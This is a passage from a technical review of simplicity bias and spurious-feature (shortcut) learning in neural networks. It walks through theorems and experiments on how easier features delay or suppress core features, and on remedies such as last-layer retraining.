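Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analyze early training under cross-entropy for almost any dataset. Their network has a fixed number of units with a slightly smoothed ReLU, both layers learn in continuous time, and the starting weights are extremely small. Let v be a unit's incoming weights and h its outgoing weight. While the weights are small, every residual weight is close to one half, and each unit follows

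dh/dt = G(v) and dv/dt = h·∇G(v),

where G(v) is half the average of y·ReLU(v·x) over the training examples and ∇G is its gradient. These equations contain no other unit, so the units develop independently. Each unit grows exponentially at a rate that depends on the value of G in its current direction, and training also turns it towards directions where it can grow faster.

In Shah and colleagues' data, when the classes are equally common, a unit pointing along x₁ grows at a rate of 1/4 and a unit pointing along x₂ at a rate of 1/8. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second would have grown only about 32-fold, even if training didn't also turn it towards x₁.

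Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, only units near the directions with the largest values of |G| become prominent. The others stay so small that they hardly affect the output. A second theorem extends this to the point where the weights reach a moderate size, provided no training example is nearly perpendicular to one of these directions. A network with thousands of units then behaves like one with a single unit per direction, and the number of directions depends on the data, not the width.

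This clustering isn't always harmful, because the prominent units learn the core feature if it has the largest |G|. In the paper's own example, which has no shortcut, the data form four clusters. One class lies on opposite sides of the origin along x₁ and the other on opposite sides along x₂, so no straight line separates them. The four directions with the largest |G| point at the clusters. When the clusters are tight, a network with 20 units learns all four directions with a probability of at least about 98.7 percent.

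What happens to these units after unlimited training is less certain. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the whole network converges to the same four directions, but they assume that a four-unit network started near those directions does too. They support this assumption only with simulations, though they prove that the four-unit network reaches perfect training accuracy from a limited range of starting weights and that the assumed end point is a local maximum of the normalized margin. In another simulation, with 4,096 ReLU units, almost all the units ended up in the predicted directions. If the assumption holds, long training erases any other features that the random starting weights provided, and an experiment on joined images gives some support for this.

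### Can the nonlinear feature vanish completely?

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that the network completely neglects the nonlinear features in a broader family of datasets, which have one linear feature and many nonlinear ones. They assume the inputs are independent of one another within each class. The input x₁ separates the classes with a gap of at least γ on either side of zero. For every other input, the possible values include 0 in one class and both −1 and +1 in the other, so no single threshold on that input separates the classes. At least one of these nonlinear inputs also predicts the label perfectly.

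Their main theorem concerns the feature-learning regime, with infinitely many ReLU units, bias terms, cross-entropy loss and continuous time. The starting weights have a fixed size, but the network divides its output by the number of units. If γ is at least 1 and training converges, the final network is, apart from its overall scale,

f(x) = ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁).

None of the nonlinear inputs appears in this formula, however many there are. The result relies on an earlier theorem that such networks approach a maximum-margin solution, so it also requires that theorem's technical conditions. It doesn't establish that training converges or how long convergence would take.

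A calculation with γ = 1 illustrates why the maximum-margin solution leaves x₂ out. If a unit's incoming weights and bias have a combined norm of 1, it can output 1.41 on every example of its class by responding to x₁. If it responds to x₂ alone, it outputs 1 on the examples where x₂ is +1 and 0 on those where x₂ is −1. The network therefore gets a larger margin from the same weight norm by using the linear feature.

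Shah and colleagues instead suggest that a large-margin network should rely on the two features equally. This is compatible with the theorem because they mean the margin in input space, whereas the theorem concerns the margin relative to the size of the weights.

Morwani and colleagues prove a much narrower result for the linearized regime. They assume that x₁ is exactly γ times the label, and that every other input is 0 for one class and ±1 for the other. They also require γ to be small compared with √d, where d is large, but at least 7, so the linear feature is at least seven times as large as any single nonlinear one. In an infinitely wide network, the maximum-margin classifier then predicts the same class even if all the nonlinear inputs are replaced with those from a different example. The theorem covers only the predicted class, so the nonlinear inputs could still affect the logit.

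The researchers looked for both patterns in one-hidden-layer networks trained on the output of a fixed, pretrained image network. The hidden weights used far fewer directions as training went on in the feature-learning regime, but continued to use many in the linearized regime, although the output there still depended on only a few. On Waterbirds, replacing everything outside three directions lowered accuracy only from 91.9 to 91.5 percent in the feature-learning regime, and replacing everything outside six lowered it from 90.5 to 89.7 percent in the linearized regime. A new network could still classify well using what lay outside these directions, so the original networks had left useful information unused. The experiment doesn't show whether that information came from the bird or the background.

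### An XOR core feature with a linear shortcut

In the theorems of Shah, Morwani and their colleagues, the linear feature always predicts the label correctly, so no training example would correct a network for relying on it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds such examples. Each input in this paper's data has d coordinates equal to ±1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, so it is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. This XOR is the core feature. The shortcut is the third coordinate, x₃, which equals the label except in a minority fraction q of examples. The remaining coordinates are random.

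The network averages the outputs of its ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, using fresh examples at every step. Each unit starts with an outgoing weight of size θ and an incoming weight vector of length θ. The proof requires θ to shrink faster than a power of 1/log d. It also requires more than about log⁵ d hidden units and batches larger than about d·log⁶(d)/θ², ignoring constants.

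Under Theorem 3.2, the trained network relies almost entirely on the shortcut if q shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. With high probability, it correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − d^(−C) of majority examples and at most d^(−C) of minority examples, where C is a positive constant. This holds after at most order log(d)/η training steps, where η is the learning rate. LaBonte and Muthukumar compare this with an earlier proof that SGD learns XOR from about the same number of examples when there is no shortcut. That comparison is the control needed to claim that the shortcut suppresses the core feature. But the theorem covers a finite training time, so it doesn't show that the network would never learn the core feature.

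The condition on q concerns the limit as the number of inputs grows. A minority fraction of 1/√d satisfies it, but no fixed fraction does, however small. The theorem therefore gives no threshold for a particular dataset, such as one with 5 percent exceptions.

### Sign alignment and rapid growth

The proof divides training into phases. Let w_s be a unit's weight on the shortcut and w_c its weight on the combination of x₁ and x₂ that helps it compute the core feature. Both start at around θ/√d, because the unit's incoming weight vector has length θ spread over d inputs. The outgoing weight h starts at size θ. In this section, one unit of time is 1/η training steps.

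A unit supports the shortcut when h and w_s have the same sign. About half the units start with opposite signs, but this doesn't last. While all residual weights are close to one half, the shortcut weight follows approximately

dw_s/dt = (½ − q)·h.

Because w_s starts about √d times smaller than h, a small change is enough to reverse its sign. With 10,000 inputs and q = 0.1, this reversal takes about 0.025 time units for a typical unit.

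Once the signs agree, the shortcut weight w_s grows exponentially, because a larger w_s increases the gradient for h and a larger h increases the gradient for w_s. The same happened on each path of the earlier two-path model. After a time of order log log d, the shortcut outweighs everything else in each unit, and the network's prediction equals x₃ on nearly every example. Majority examples then have positive margins, and minority examples have negative margins of about the same size.

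At this stage the core feature grows more slowly than the shortcut. Its weight starts at about the same size, and the bound on its growth has the same exponential form, but the constant term that starts the growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. LaBonte and Muthukumar conclude that the core feature lags because of this smaller term, not because the shortcut is suppressing it yet. Their proof gives only an upper bound on core growth in this phase, so it doesn't rule out some interference.

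### How the majority margin enters the core gradient

Most of the training time belongs to the second phase, in which the core feature is actively suppressed. To see how, take two examples that are identical except that x₁ and x₂ have both changed sign. They have the same label, the same shortcut value and the same noise. If w_c raises a unit's input on one of them, it lowers the input on the other by the same amount, so the two examples push w_c in opposite directions. The core gradient is therefore proportional to the average over such pairs of

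r·α − r′·α′.

Here r and r′ are the residual weights of the two examples, and α and α′ are each 1 if its example activates the unit and 0 otherwise. The core weight receives a gradient only if exactly one example activates the unit or the residual weights differ.

LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, apart from constants and a negligible remainder, the core weight's growth rate under the logistic loss is at most

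|h|·[M·exp(−c·m) + P].

In this formula, m is the majority margin, c is any constant below 1, M is the largest value of |h|·|w_c| in the network, and P is the probability that only one example of a pair activates the unit.

The majority margin enters through exp(−c·m). At large margins, the residual weight hardly changes with the margin. Two examples with margins of 0 and 0.02 have residual weights that differ by 0.005, but at margins of 4 and 4.02 the difference is only 0.00035. The same cancellation affects the minority. At margins of −4 and −3.98, both residual weights are about 0.98, and they again differ by only 0.00035. The examples that contradict the shortcut therefore strongly influence the network, but almost none of that influence reaches the core weight in these units.

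The other term, P, shrinks because the shortcut, x₃, alone determines whether a unit is active when w_s is much larger than the unit's other weights. Either both examples of a pair then activate the unit or neither does. If w_s is four times the combined length of the noise weights, P is about 3,000 times smaller than it would be without the shortcut, for the same core and noise weights. This part of the suppression doesn't involve residual weights, so it isn't gradient starvation as defined here, but the theorem combines the two mechanisms.

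Suppose both examples in a pair activate a unit, and w_c changes the unit's output in the same direction as the rest of the network. By the formula for the pairs, the net gradient then reduces w_c, because the example with the larger margin has the smaller residual weight. Units that the shortcut controls are therefore poorly suited to learning the core feature, which needs units that respond to only one example of a pair.

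### Why the theorem needs so few exceptions

The shortcut weight also grows more slowly in the second phase. Majority examples push it up and minority examples push it down. If majority examples have residual weight r, minority examples have residual weight 1 − r, because their margins are equal and opposite. The relative growth rate of w_s is then

(1 − q)·r − q·(1 − r) = r − q.

The shortcut keeps growing as long as the majority's residual weight r is larger than the minority fraction q. The proof follows the majority margin until it reaches order log log d, when r has fallen to roughly 1/log d, so q must be smaller than that for the shortcut to grow throughout. LaBonte and Muthukumar say this is the only step that needs the condition on q. Even when d is a million, log log d is only 2.6, so the theorem covers a period when the margins are still modest.

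If q stays constant instead, the analysis of the first phase still applies, so the network starts by learning the shortcut. Growth in the second phase stops when r = q, at a margin of log((1 − q)/q). At that margin, the network's confidence in the label that the shortcut indicates equals the shortcut's accuracy, 1 − q.

### When the core feature catches up

The evidence for what happens next comes mostly from simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks with d = 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, using a learning rate of 0.05, an initial weight scale of 0.01 and batches of 5,000 fresh examples. When the minority fraction was large enough, several units began to learn the core feature at around step 500, and their core weights grew larger than the shortcut weights. In similar runs with 50 units, the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. At small minority fractions, the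 minority margins stayed strongly negative.

The two features ended up in different units. Units with large core weights had small shortcut weights, and vice versa. Qiu and colleagues also found this separation in parity tasks. It fits the pair calculation, in which the core feature needs units that the shortcut doesn't control. The network also kept the shortcut after learning the core feature.

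To estimate how long catching up takes, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce the second phase to equations for a single representative unit. They set |h| = w_s and give majority and minority examples the margins

m_maj = |h|·(w_c + w_s) and m_min = |h|·(w_c − w_s).

With r_maj and r_min as the corresponding residual weights, the two weights follow

dw_c/dt = h²·[(1 − q)·r_maj + q·r_min]·w_c

dw_s/dt = |h|·[(1 − q)·r_maj − q·r_min].

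While w_c is negligible, the shortcut weight settles where w_s² = log((1 − q)/q). At that point r_maj = q and r_min = 1 − q, so the second bracket is zero and the first is 2q(1 − q). The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q)·log((1 − q)/q).

Starting from w₀, it equals the shortcut weight after a time of log(w_s/w₀)/R. The table gives this crossing time for w₀ = 0.001.

| Minority fraction (q) | Shortcut weight | Growth rate of core weight (R) | Crossing time | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
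|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 571 | 11,400 |

In this model, the core feature eventually overtakes the shortcut for any fixed q above zero, but the crossing time is very long when exceptions are rare. Reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 makes it almost seven times as long. The starting weight w₀ matters less because the crossing time depends on it only logarithmically. Reducing w₀ tenfold raises the crossing time from 18 to 24 at q = 0.1 and from 571 to about 740 at q = 0.001.

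The crossing time is proved for the simplified equations, not for the full network. The proof assumes that the shortcut weight has already settled, and it ignores the effect of the growing core weight on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that ignoring this effect shifts the crossing time by an amount that doesn't depend on w₀. Starting from small weights instead adds a delay of order log(1/θ).

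A more serious problem is that the equations treat an upper limit on core growth as its actual speed. They also let the core weight raise the margin of every example, but in a ReLU unit that the shortcut controls, a weight on x₁ and x₂ raises the output on one example of a pair and lowers it on the other. The model puts both features in one unit, whereas the simulated networks learned them in separate units. Its crossing times are more useful as evidence that rare exceptions delay when a network learns the core feature than as predictions of when a real network would learn it.

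The simplified equations also raise doubts about the paper's informal explanation of why the shortcut weights rose and then fell in the simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the shortcut overshoots its settling point and then shrinks, which lets the core feature grow. But their lemma shows that, without a core feature, the shortcut weight approaches its settling point steadily and never overshoots. In the simplified model, it falls only once the core weight is large enough to raise the majority margins. The decline in the simulations could therefore be a result of learning the core feature rather than its cause.

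Just Train Twice, a method for correcting shortcuts, uses the mistakes of an early network to find minority examples. That network must therefore be trained until the end of the first phase, when its mistakes match the minority group. Another method, discarding majority examples, raises q, which slows the shortcut's early growth. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.3, for instance, reduces the factor ½ − q from 0.45 to 0.2.

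These XOR results all assume fresh examples at every step, so the network can't memorize the minority examples. With a fixed training set, a large network could fit those examples through their noise, as in the maximum-margin models. The residual weights on those examples would then fall, which could leave too little gradient for the core feature to catch up.

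## How much does an easier spurious feature slow the learning of the core feature?

In the XOR model above, the shortcut was a single input. Qiu and colleagues study nonlinear shortcuts, so they can test how the delay depends on both the shortcut's complexity and how often it agrees with the label.

### Features built from logical functions

Each input in their dataset is a list of values equal to +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of one set of positions and always equals the label. The shortcut is a simpler function of the same kind, computed from a separate set of positions, and the remaining positions are random. To generate an example, the researchers first decide whether the two features will agree, which happens with probability 1 − q, and then draw an input at random from all those that fit that decision. This lets them vary the complexity of either feature without changing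 q, which would be difficult with photographs.

The experiments use the parities and staircases compared earlier, except that a staircase here outputs only the sign of its sum. Typically, a 4-bit parity competes with a 10-bit one, or a 7-bit staircase with a 14-bit one.

The network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. SGD trains it on cross-entropy with fresh examples throughout, in batches of 64. The researchers track two measures for each feature:

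- **Correlation** compares the network's predictions with the feature on inputs where the core feature and the shortcut are independent. A network that follows only the shortcut has a core correlation of 0. A core correlation of 0.95 means 97.5 percent accuracy.
- **Decodable correlation** is the same quantity after a new output layer, trained on data with equal groups, has replaced the old one.

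The control sets q to 0.5, which makes the shortcut useless for predicting the label. The slowdown is the extra training needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95, compared with this control.

### Deriving the slowdown

Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs almost zero. As in the XOR model, the shortcut stops growing when the majority margin reaches log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.20 at q = 0.1 and 4.60 at q = 0.01. This is the best logit for a predictor that uses only the shortcut. At this margin, majority examples have residual weight q and minority examples have residual weight 1 − q.

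The core feature agrees with the label in both groups, so their contributions to its gradient add up. The majority contributes (1 − q)·q and the minority q·(1 − q), for a total of 2q(1 − q). In the control, every residual weight is one half and the total is one half. The shortcut therefore multiplies the core feature's gradient by

2q(1 − q) / ½ = 4q(1 − q).

The two groups now have equal influence, so the rest of the network learns as if from balanced data, but with a smaller gradient. The paper's proof shows that the gradient is multiplied by 4q(1 − q), although its wording could suggest that the gradient falls by this amount. At q = 0.01, the gradient falls by 96 percent.

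If learning speed is proportional to the gradient, training time increases by the inverse of the factor.

| Shortcut agrees with the label | Core gradient multiplied by | Training time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 25 |

The last column is a rough guide, because the factor applies only after the network has learned the shortcut and while the core feature's contribution is still negligible. The slowdown eases as the core feature's margin grows. Under the paper's loss formula, the factor then rises towards 2√(q(1 − q)), which is 0.6 at q = 0.1 and 0.2 at q = 0.01. The growth rate that determined the crossing time in the simplified XOR model also contains the product 2q(1 − q).

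### Correlation strength and complexity

In the experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature changed little until the shortcut agreed with it on about 80 percent of examples, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold may arise because the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only when the correlation is strong enough, and because a strong correlation makes the shortcut harder to unlearn.

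The first reason holds only for features of similar complexity. By their formula for the initial gradients, with 21 inputs and a 10-bit core parity, an 8-bit shortcut has the larger gradient once it agrees with the label on about 82 percent of examples, while a 4-bit shortcut does so at only 52 percent. A separate threshold may be unnecessary anyway, because the inverse of 4q(1 − q) rises slowly up to 80 percent agreement and then steeply.

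Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays. The factor 4q(1 − q) doesn't depend on complexity, but a network learns a simple shortcut sooner, so the reduced gradient applies for more of the training run. Suppose a network learns the core feature at full speed until it has learned the shortcut, and then at 0.36 of that speed, as at q = 0.1. If the shortcut takes a tenth of the time that the core feature would take alone, learning the core feature takes 2.6 times as long as it would alone. If the shortcut takes nine tenths of that time, learning the core feature takes only 18 percent longer.

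Qiu and colleagues report that even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature can slow learning substantially, which suggests this estimate is too low. The reduction in residual weights probably starts earlier than the estimate assumes, because a shortcut can begin to lower them before the network has fully learned it.

### Separate units and a shortcut that stays

The derivation assumes that different parts of the network compute the two features, and most hidden units did specialize in the experiments. Some developed large weights on the shortcut's bits early and kept them. The units that later learned the core feature had not responded strongly to the shortcut at the start. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a unit dominated by the shortcut receives no gradient towards the core feature. One of these conditions is that the unit's core part responds equally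 strongly to every input. They note that such units take up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature.

Their evidence for separate units in image networks is weaker. They trained one new output layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, then counted the units in the last hidden layer that each relied on. On Waterbirds, using a standard 50-layer network, the two output layers relied on 135 and 72 of the 2,048 units, with 6 in common. This is evidence against heavy mixing of the two features, but it doesn't show that training separated them, because two random sets of those sizes would share about 5 units.

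Kirichenko and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the contributions can be treated as separate. They found that, for a network trained on Waterbirds, the logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

The network also kept the shortcut after it had learned the core feature. When the shortcut agreed with the label on 90 percent of examples, it remained decodable and the units encoding it kept large output weights, even with regularization. At about 60 percent agreement, the shortcut faded as the core feature grew.

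Qiu and colleagues explain this by calculating the shortcut margin that minimizes the loss for a given core margin. As the core margin grows without limit, their formula gives a shortcut margin of ½·log((1 − q)/q), not zero as they state. This is half the margin at which the shortcut originally settled, so at q = 0.01 the shortcut margin falls only from 4.60 to 2.30. This still lets the network classify every example correctly. With a core margin of 5, majority examples have a margin of about 7.3 and minority examples about 2.7, so a network that has fully learned the core feature can be less confident when the shortcut disagrees with it.

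The optimizer also affects how much of the shortcut remains. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained networks on the same kind of staircase data with SGD and with Adam. Adam gave higher test accuracy, and it made the core feature more decodable and the shortcut less decodable.

### When a delay becomes a failure

A network that kept receiving fresh examples eventually learned the core feature, even at 99 percent agreement. Whether a trained network has learned the feature therefore depends on how much training and data it received.

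Suppose a network needs 100 passes of 10,000 fresh examples to learn the core feature in the control. At q = 0.01, the formula would raise this to as many as 2,500 passes, or 25 million examples. If training stopped after 500 passes, the network could appear unable to learn the feature. Early stopping based on ordinary validation accuracy would make this more likely, because the shortcut alone gives 99 percent accuracy on data like the training set.

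A fixed dataset can slow the core feature further because the network sees the same minority examples repeatedly and can memorize them. Drawing 25 million examples from a set of 20,000 means showing each one 1,250 times. As in the earlier models with private noise, memorization lowers the residual weights that would otherwise help the core feature. At q = 0.1, the minority contributes a gradient of 0.09 before memorization. If memorization raises the minority margins to 2, this falls to 0.012. The shortcut then has less opposing it and grows until the majority's contribution also falls to 0.012. Together, the two groups give the core feature about 5 percent of its initial gradient in the control, instead of 36 percent.

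That calculation is an illustration. Qiu and colleagues did not measure memorization this way, but their experiments with fixed datasets show the predicted harm. When they trained on 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. Staircase runs were more consistent, but a stronger spurious correlation again led to worse final performance.

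### Can a new last layer recover the core feature?

Last-layer retraining tests whether a neglected core feature is decodable. It keeps the hidden layers fixed and trains a new output layer, usually on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied the method to several benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks pretrained on ImageNet and for networks trained from random weights.

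| Dataset and starting weights | Ordinary training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, random | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, pretrained | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, random | 39.8% | 85.0% |

The CelebA results are good evidence that ordinary training learns a neglected core feature, because the gain is slightly larger without pretraining (45 points, compared with 41). The Waterbirds results are not good evidence of this, because most of the information about birds in the pretrained network could have come from ImageNet pretraining. A new output layer on ImageNet features that were never trained on Waterbirds reaches 88.7 percent, while retraining the last layer of a network without pretraining brings the worst group only slightly above chance.

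Kirichenko and colleagues also tested correlations of different strengths, using handwritten digits in five classes, each associated with a colour. When colour matched the class in 95 percent of training images, worst-group accuracy was 40.8 percent, and a new output layer raised it to 91.6 percent. When colour matched in 99.5 percent, the new layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to 80.4 percent. A network trained without any correlation scored 94.5 percent. The core feature became somewhat harder to decode as exceptions became rarer, but the new layer still decoded it far better than the original one did.

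Some of this decodability may come from general image features that the network developed while learning the shortcut. To test this, the researchers trained a network on simple digits alone, then trained a new output layer to classify the harder half of the joined images described at the start. It scored 92.5 percent on the harder digits, 92.1 percent on clothing and 61.4 percent on cars and trucks, although the hidden layers had never trained on any of them. When the shortcut matched every training label, networks trained on the joined images did no better than this on clothing or on cars and trucks. They did better on all three when 1 or 5 percent of the training examples broke the correlation, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that a few exceptions are enough for the network to learn the core feature.

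*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare ordinary training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent with ordinary training and 90.6 percent with group DRO. Retraining the last layer of both networks changed these to 91.1 and 90.0 percent. Across the datasets, the specialized training methods kept an advantage of at most 1 to 2 points after retraining. Their benefit came mostly from how the output layer weighted the features, not from better hidden features. The choice of pretraining had a much larger effect on feature quality.

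In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiment, retraining on balanced data worked by almost removing the shortcut units from the output. It reduced the average output weight from 1.53 to 0.57 for core units and from 0.97 to 0.01 for shortcut units. Retraining on the original unbalanced data also greatly reduced the shortcut units' average weight, from 0.97 to 0.16.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that last-layer retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data. They attribute the method's success mainly to better group balance, even in variants that balance the groups only indirectly. The evidence that core features are decodable still stands, because balanced data can help a new output layer only if the hidden activations contain the feature. But for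 retraining to help, someone usually needs to know which examples contradict the shortcut.

A second challenge is that the two features may share units. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert studied photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, coloured patches appeared beside 46 percent of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent. However, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 percent, making them the new worst group.

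Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual units. Some units that kept large weights after retraining responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but responded to the patch instead when one was present. A new output layer can't separate two features encoded by the same unit unless other units distinguish them. The researchers caution that these activation maps may not be accurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets.

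### Why early mistakes can miss the minority

Just Train Twice and similar methods give extra weight to the examples that an early-stopped network gets wrong. Those examples match the minority group only if the network has learned the shortcut and nothing else. Qiu and colleagues found that these methods identified the minority group well for parities, where the shortcut was much easier than the core feature.

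Staircases break the assumption because the network learns both features at once. With a 13-bit core staircase and a 9-bit shortcut at q = 0.1, the label's correlation with the first bit is about 0.23 for the core staircase and 0.22 for the shortcut, so the initial signals for learning the two are almost equally strong. The network starts learning the core feature before it has learned the whole shortcut. Its mistakes then include majority examples that are difficult for other reasons, and it already classifies some minority examples correctly.

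For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples belong to the minority, and the first network misclassifies 60 of them along with 90 majority examples. Only 40 percent of these 150 examples, which are selected for extra weight, contradict the shortcut. The other 60 percent support it and offset part of the correction. Giving the selected examples five times the weight would lower the shortcut's agreement with the label from 90 to about 79 percent, whereas a perfect selection would lower it to about 64 percent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* identifies a related problem in methods that give each example a single difficulty score, which can't distinguish a difficult core feature from a misleading shortcut.

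Qiu and colleagues measured this failure by dividing the number of correctly identified minority examples by the number that were in the minority, selected as minority, or both. A perfect selection scores 1, and the selection in the example above scores 0.32. The best score stayed below 0.5 on a fixed set of 60,000 examples with a 14-bit core staircase and a 10-bit shortcut. It also stayed below 0.5 on joined images with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the shortcut.

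On the staircase data, ordinary training reached a core correlation of 0.56. The methods that relied on an early network did worse, ending between −0.31 and 0.28. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the correlation to 0.62, and a network trained on balanced data from the start reached 0.76.

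## Do datasets built from joined cues show the predicted suppression?

Joined datasets, such as the images of digits and vehicles described earlier, let researchers control how difficult each feature is and how well it predicts the label, which is hard to do with photographs. Each part of the input predicts the label on its own. After training, researchers randomize one part at a time to see which parts the network uses.

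Shah and colleagues designed the best-known datasets built from joined cues. Their theorem covers only a short period of training in a two-layer network, so the evidence for lasting neglect of harder features comes from their experiments.

### Slabs, digits and vehicles

The main synthetic inputs have 50 coordinates of two kinds. In a linear coordinate, one class takes values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a slab coordinate, the classes alternate in bands between −1 and 1. Five bands need four thresholds and seven need six, so a 7-slab coordinate is more complex than a 5-slab one. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so a network can't read any of them from a single input number.

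The main experiments use four combinations:

- one linear coordinate and 49 slab coordinates
- one 5-slab coordinate and 49 7-slab coordinates
- one noisy linear coordinate, which is uninformative on some examples, and 49 7-slab coordinates
- MNIST–CIFAR, 50,000 images that join a handwritten 0 to a car in one class and a handwritten 1 to a truck in the other

The linear and slab coordinates differ more in complexity than in size. Under the published recipe, the standard deviation is 0.61 for a linear coordinate and 0.45 for a 5-slab one, and the closest examples lie 0.1 from a threshold in both. The class averages are 0.55 and −0.55 for the linear coordinate but zero for both classes of a slab coordinate, so the first gradients favour the linear coordinate, as in the theorem.

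### What the networks used

Shah and colleagues randomized the simplest part, then the other parts, and measured accuracy and AUC. AUC measures how well the logits rank the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Networks | AUC, simplest part randomized | AUC, other parts randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
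| 5-slab and 7-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST–CIFAR | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

Control experiments establish feature suppression in the strict sense, because networks could learn the neglected parts once the easier ones were removed. GoogLeNet, an image network, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone. On the synthetic data, networks trained without the simplest coordinate reached 100 percent with the same number of examples.

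The pattern held for SGD, Adam and RMSProp (another optimizer that adapts its step sizes), each combined with four activation functions. Dropout, weight decay and adding more complex features didn't change it. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear coordinate when 249 slab coordinates also predicted the label.

Multiplying the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 made no difference either. In the earlier two-path model, larger starting weights let the weaker path contribute much more, so that model probably describes these networks poorly. A slab coordinate needs several hidden units working together, which a single path of two weights doesn't capture.

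### When the simple feature is sometimes uninformative

The noisy linear coordinate provides a harder test for the theories. On 10 percent of examples, its value falls between −0.1 and 0.1 and carries no information about the label, so a network that uses only this coordinate can reach at most 95 percent accuracy, while one that uses any of the 49 slab coordinates could reach 100 percent. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of settings for each size. The best networks scored between 94.0 and 94.9 percent on test data, and randomizing the noisy coordinate reduced their accuracy to 50 percent.

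Gradient starvation by the linear coordinate can't fully explain this result. The linear coordinate can't raise the margins of the about 4,000 ambiguous training examples. Their residual weights stay high until the network fits them in some other way, so they should keep providing a gradient towards the slabs. But training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, which suggests that the networks memorized most of these examples. Memorization would have removed the remaining gradient, as in the earlier models with private noise.

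The compression account of Marty and colleagues doesn't clearly predict the result here. A slab coordinate would save 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over the training set. A compressor would use it only if describing it took fewer than 4,000 additional bits, and the experiments don't measure that description length.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Averaging the predictions of several networks helps only if they make different mistakes. When Shah and colleagues trained networks separately on data whose coordinates were all 5-slabs, the networks relied on different coordinates. The researchers kept the training set small enough that each network scored only about 75 percent. Combining five networks raised accuracy by about 15 points, and combining ten by about 20. They repeated the experiment with 7-slabs and a linear coordinate that was uninformative on half the examples. Every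 network relied on the linear coordinate and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75 percent even when ten were combined.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, might lead it to use more features. The researchers tested this with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab coordinates. By their estimate, a network that used all the 5-slabs could withstand changes of size up to 0.30, and one that used all 20 coordinates, up to 0.62. The networks became robust to changes of up to 0.25 by using several 5-slabs, but they still ignored the 7-slabs. With changes of 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy fell to 50 percent, so the experiment doesn't show which features a network would use if it learned to withstand larger changes.

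On MNIST–CIFAR, adversarial training allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3. Accuracy on attacked images rose from almost zero to at least 98 percent, but the networks still did not use the vehicle. (Column labels in the published table contradict the text on these results, apparently by mistake.) This is weak evidence about simplicity bias, because training against such large changes favors using the digit anyway. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes of this size can hide much of a vehicle while leaving a black-and-white digit readable. Robustness tests on CIFAR images usually allow changes about a tenth as large.

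### Starting with the harder feature

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues tested whether the order of learning matters. They trained a network on 7-slab coordinates alone, then replaced a coordinate the network wasn't using with a linear one and continued training. They also tried starting from weights partway between those of the slab-trained network and those of a random one.

Networks that started closer to random weights switched completely to the linear coordinate. Those that started closer to the slab-trained network still depended on the slabs, but much less than before. Even the fully slab-trained network began to use the linear coordinate as well.

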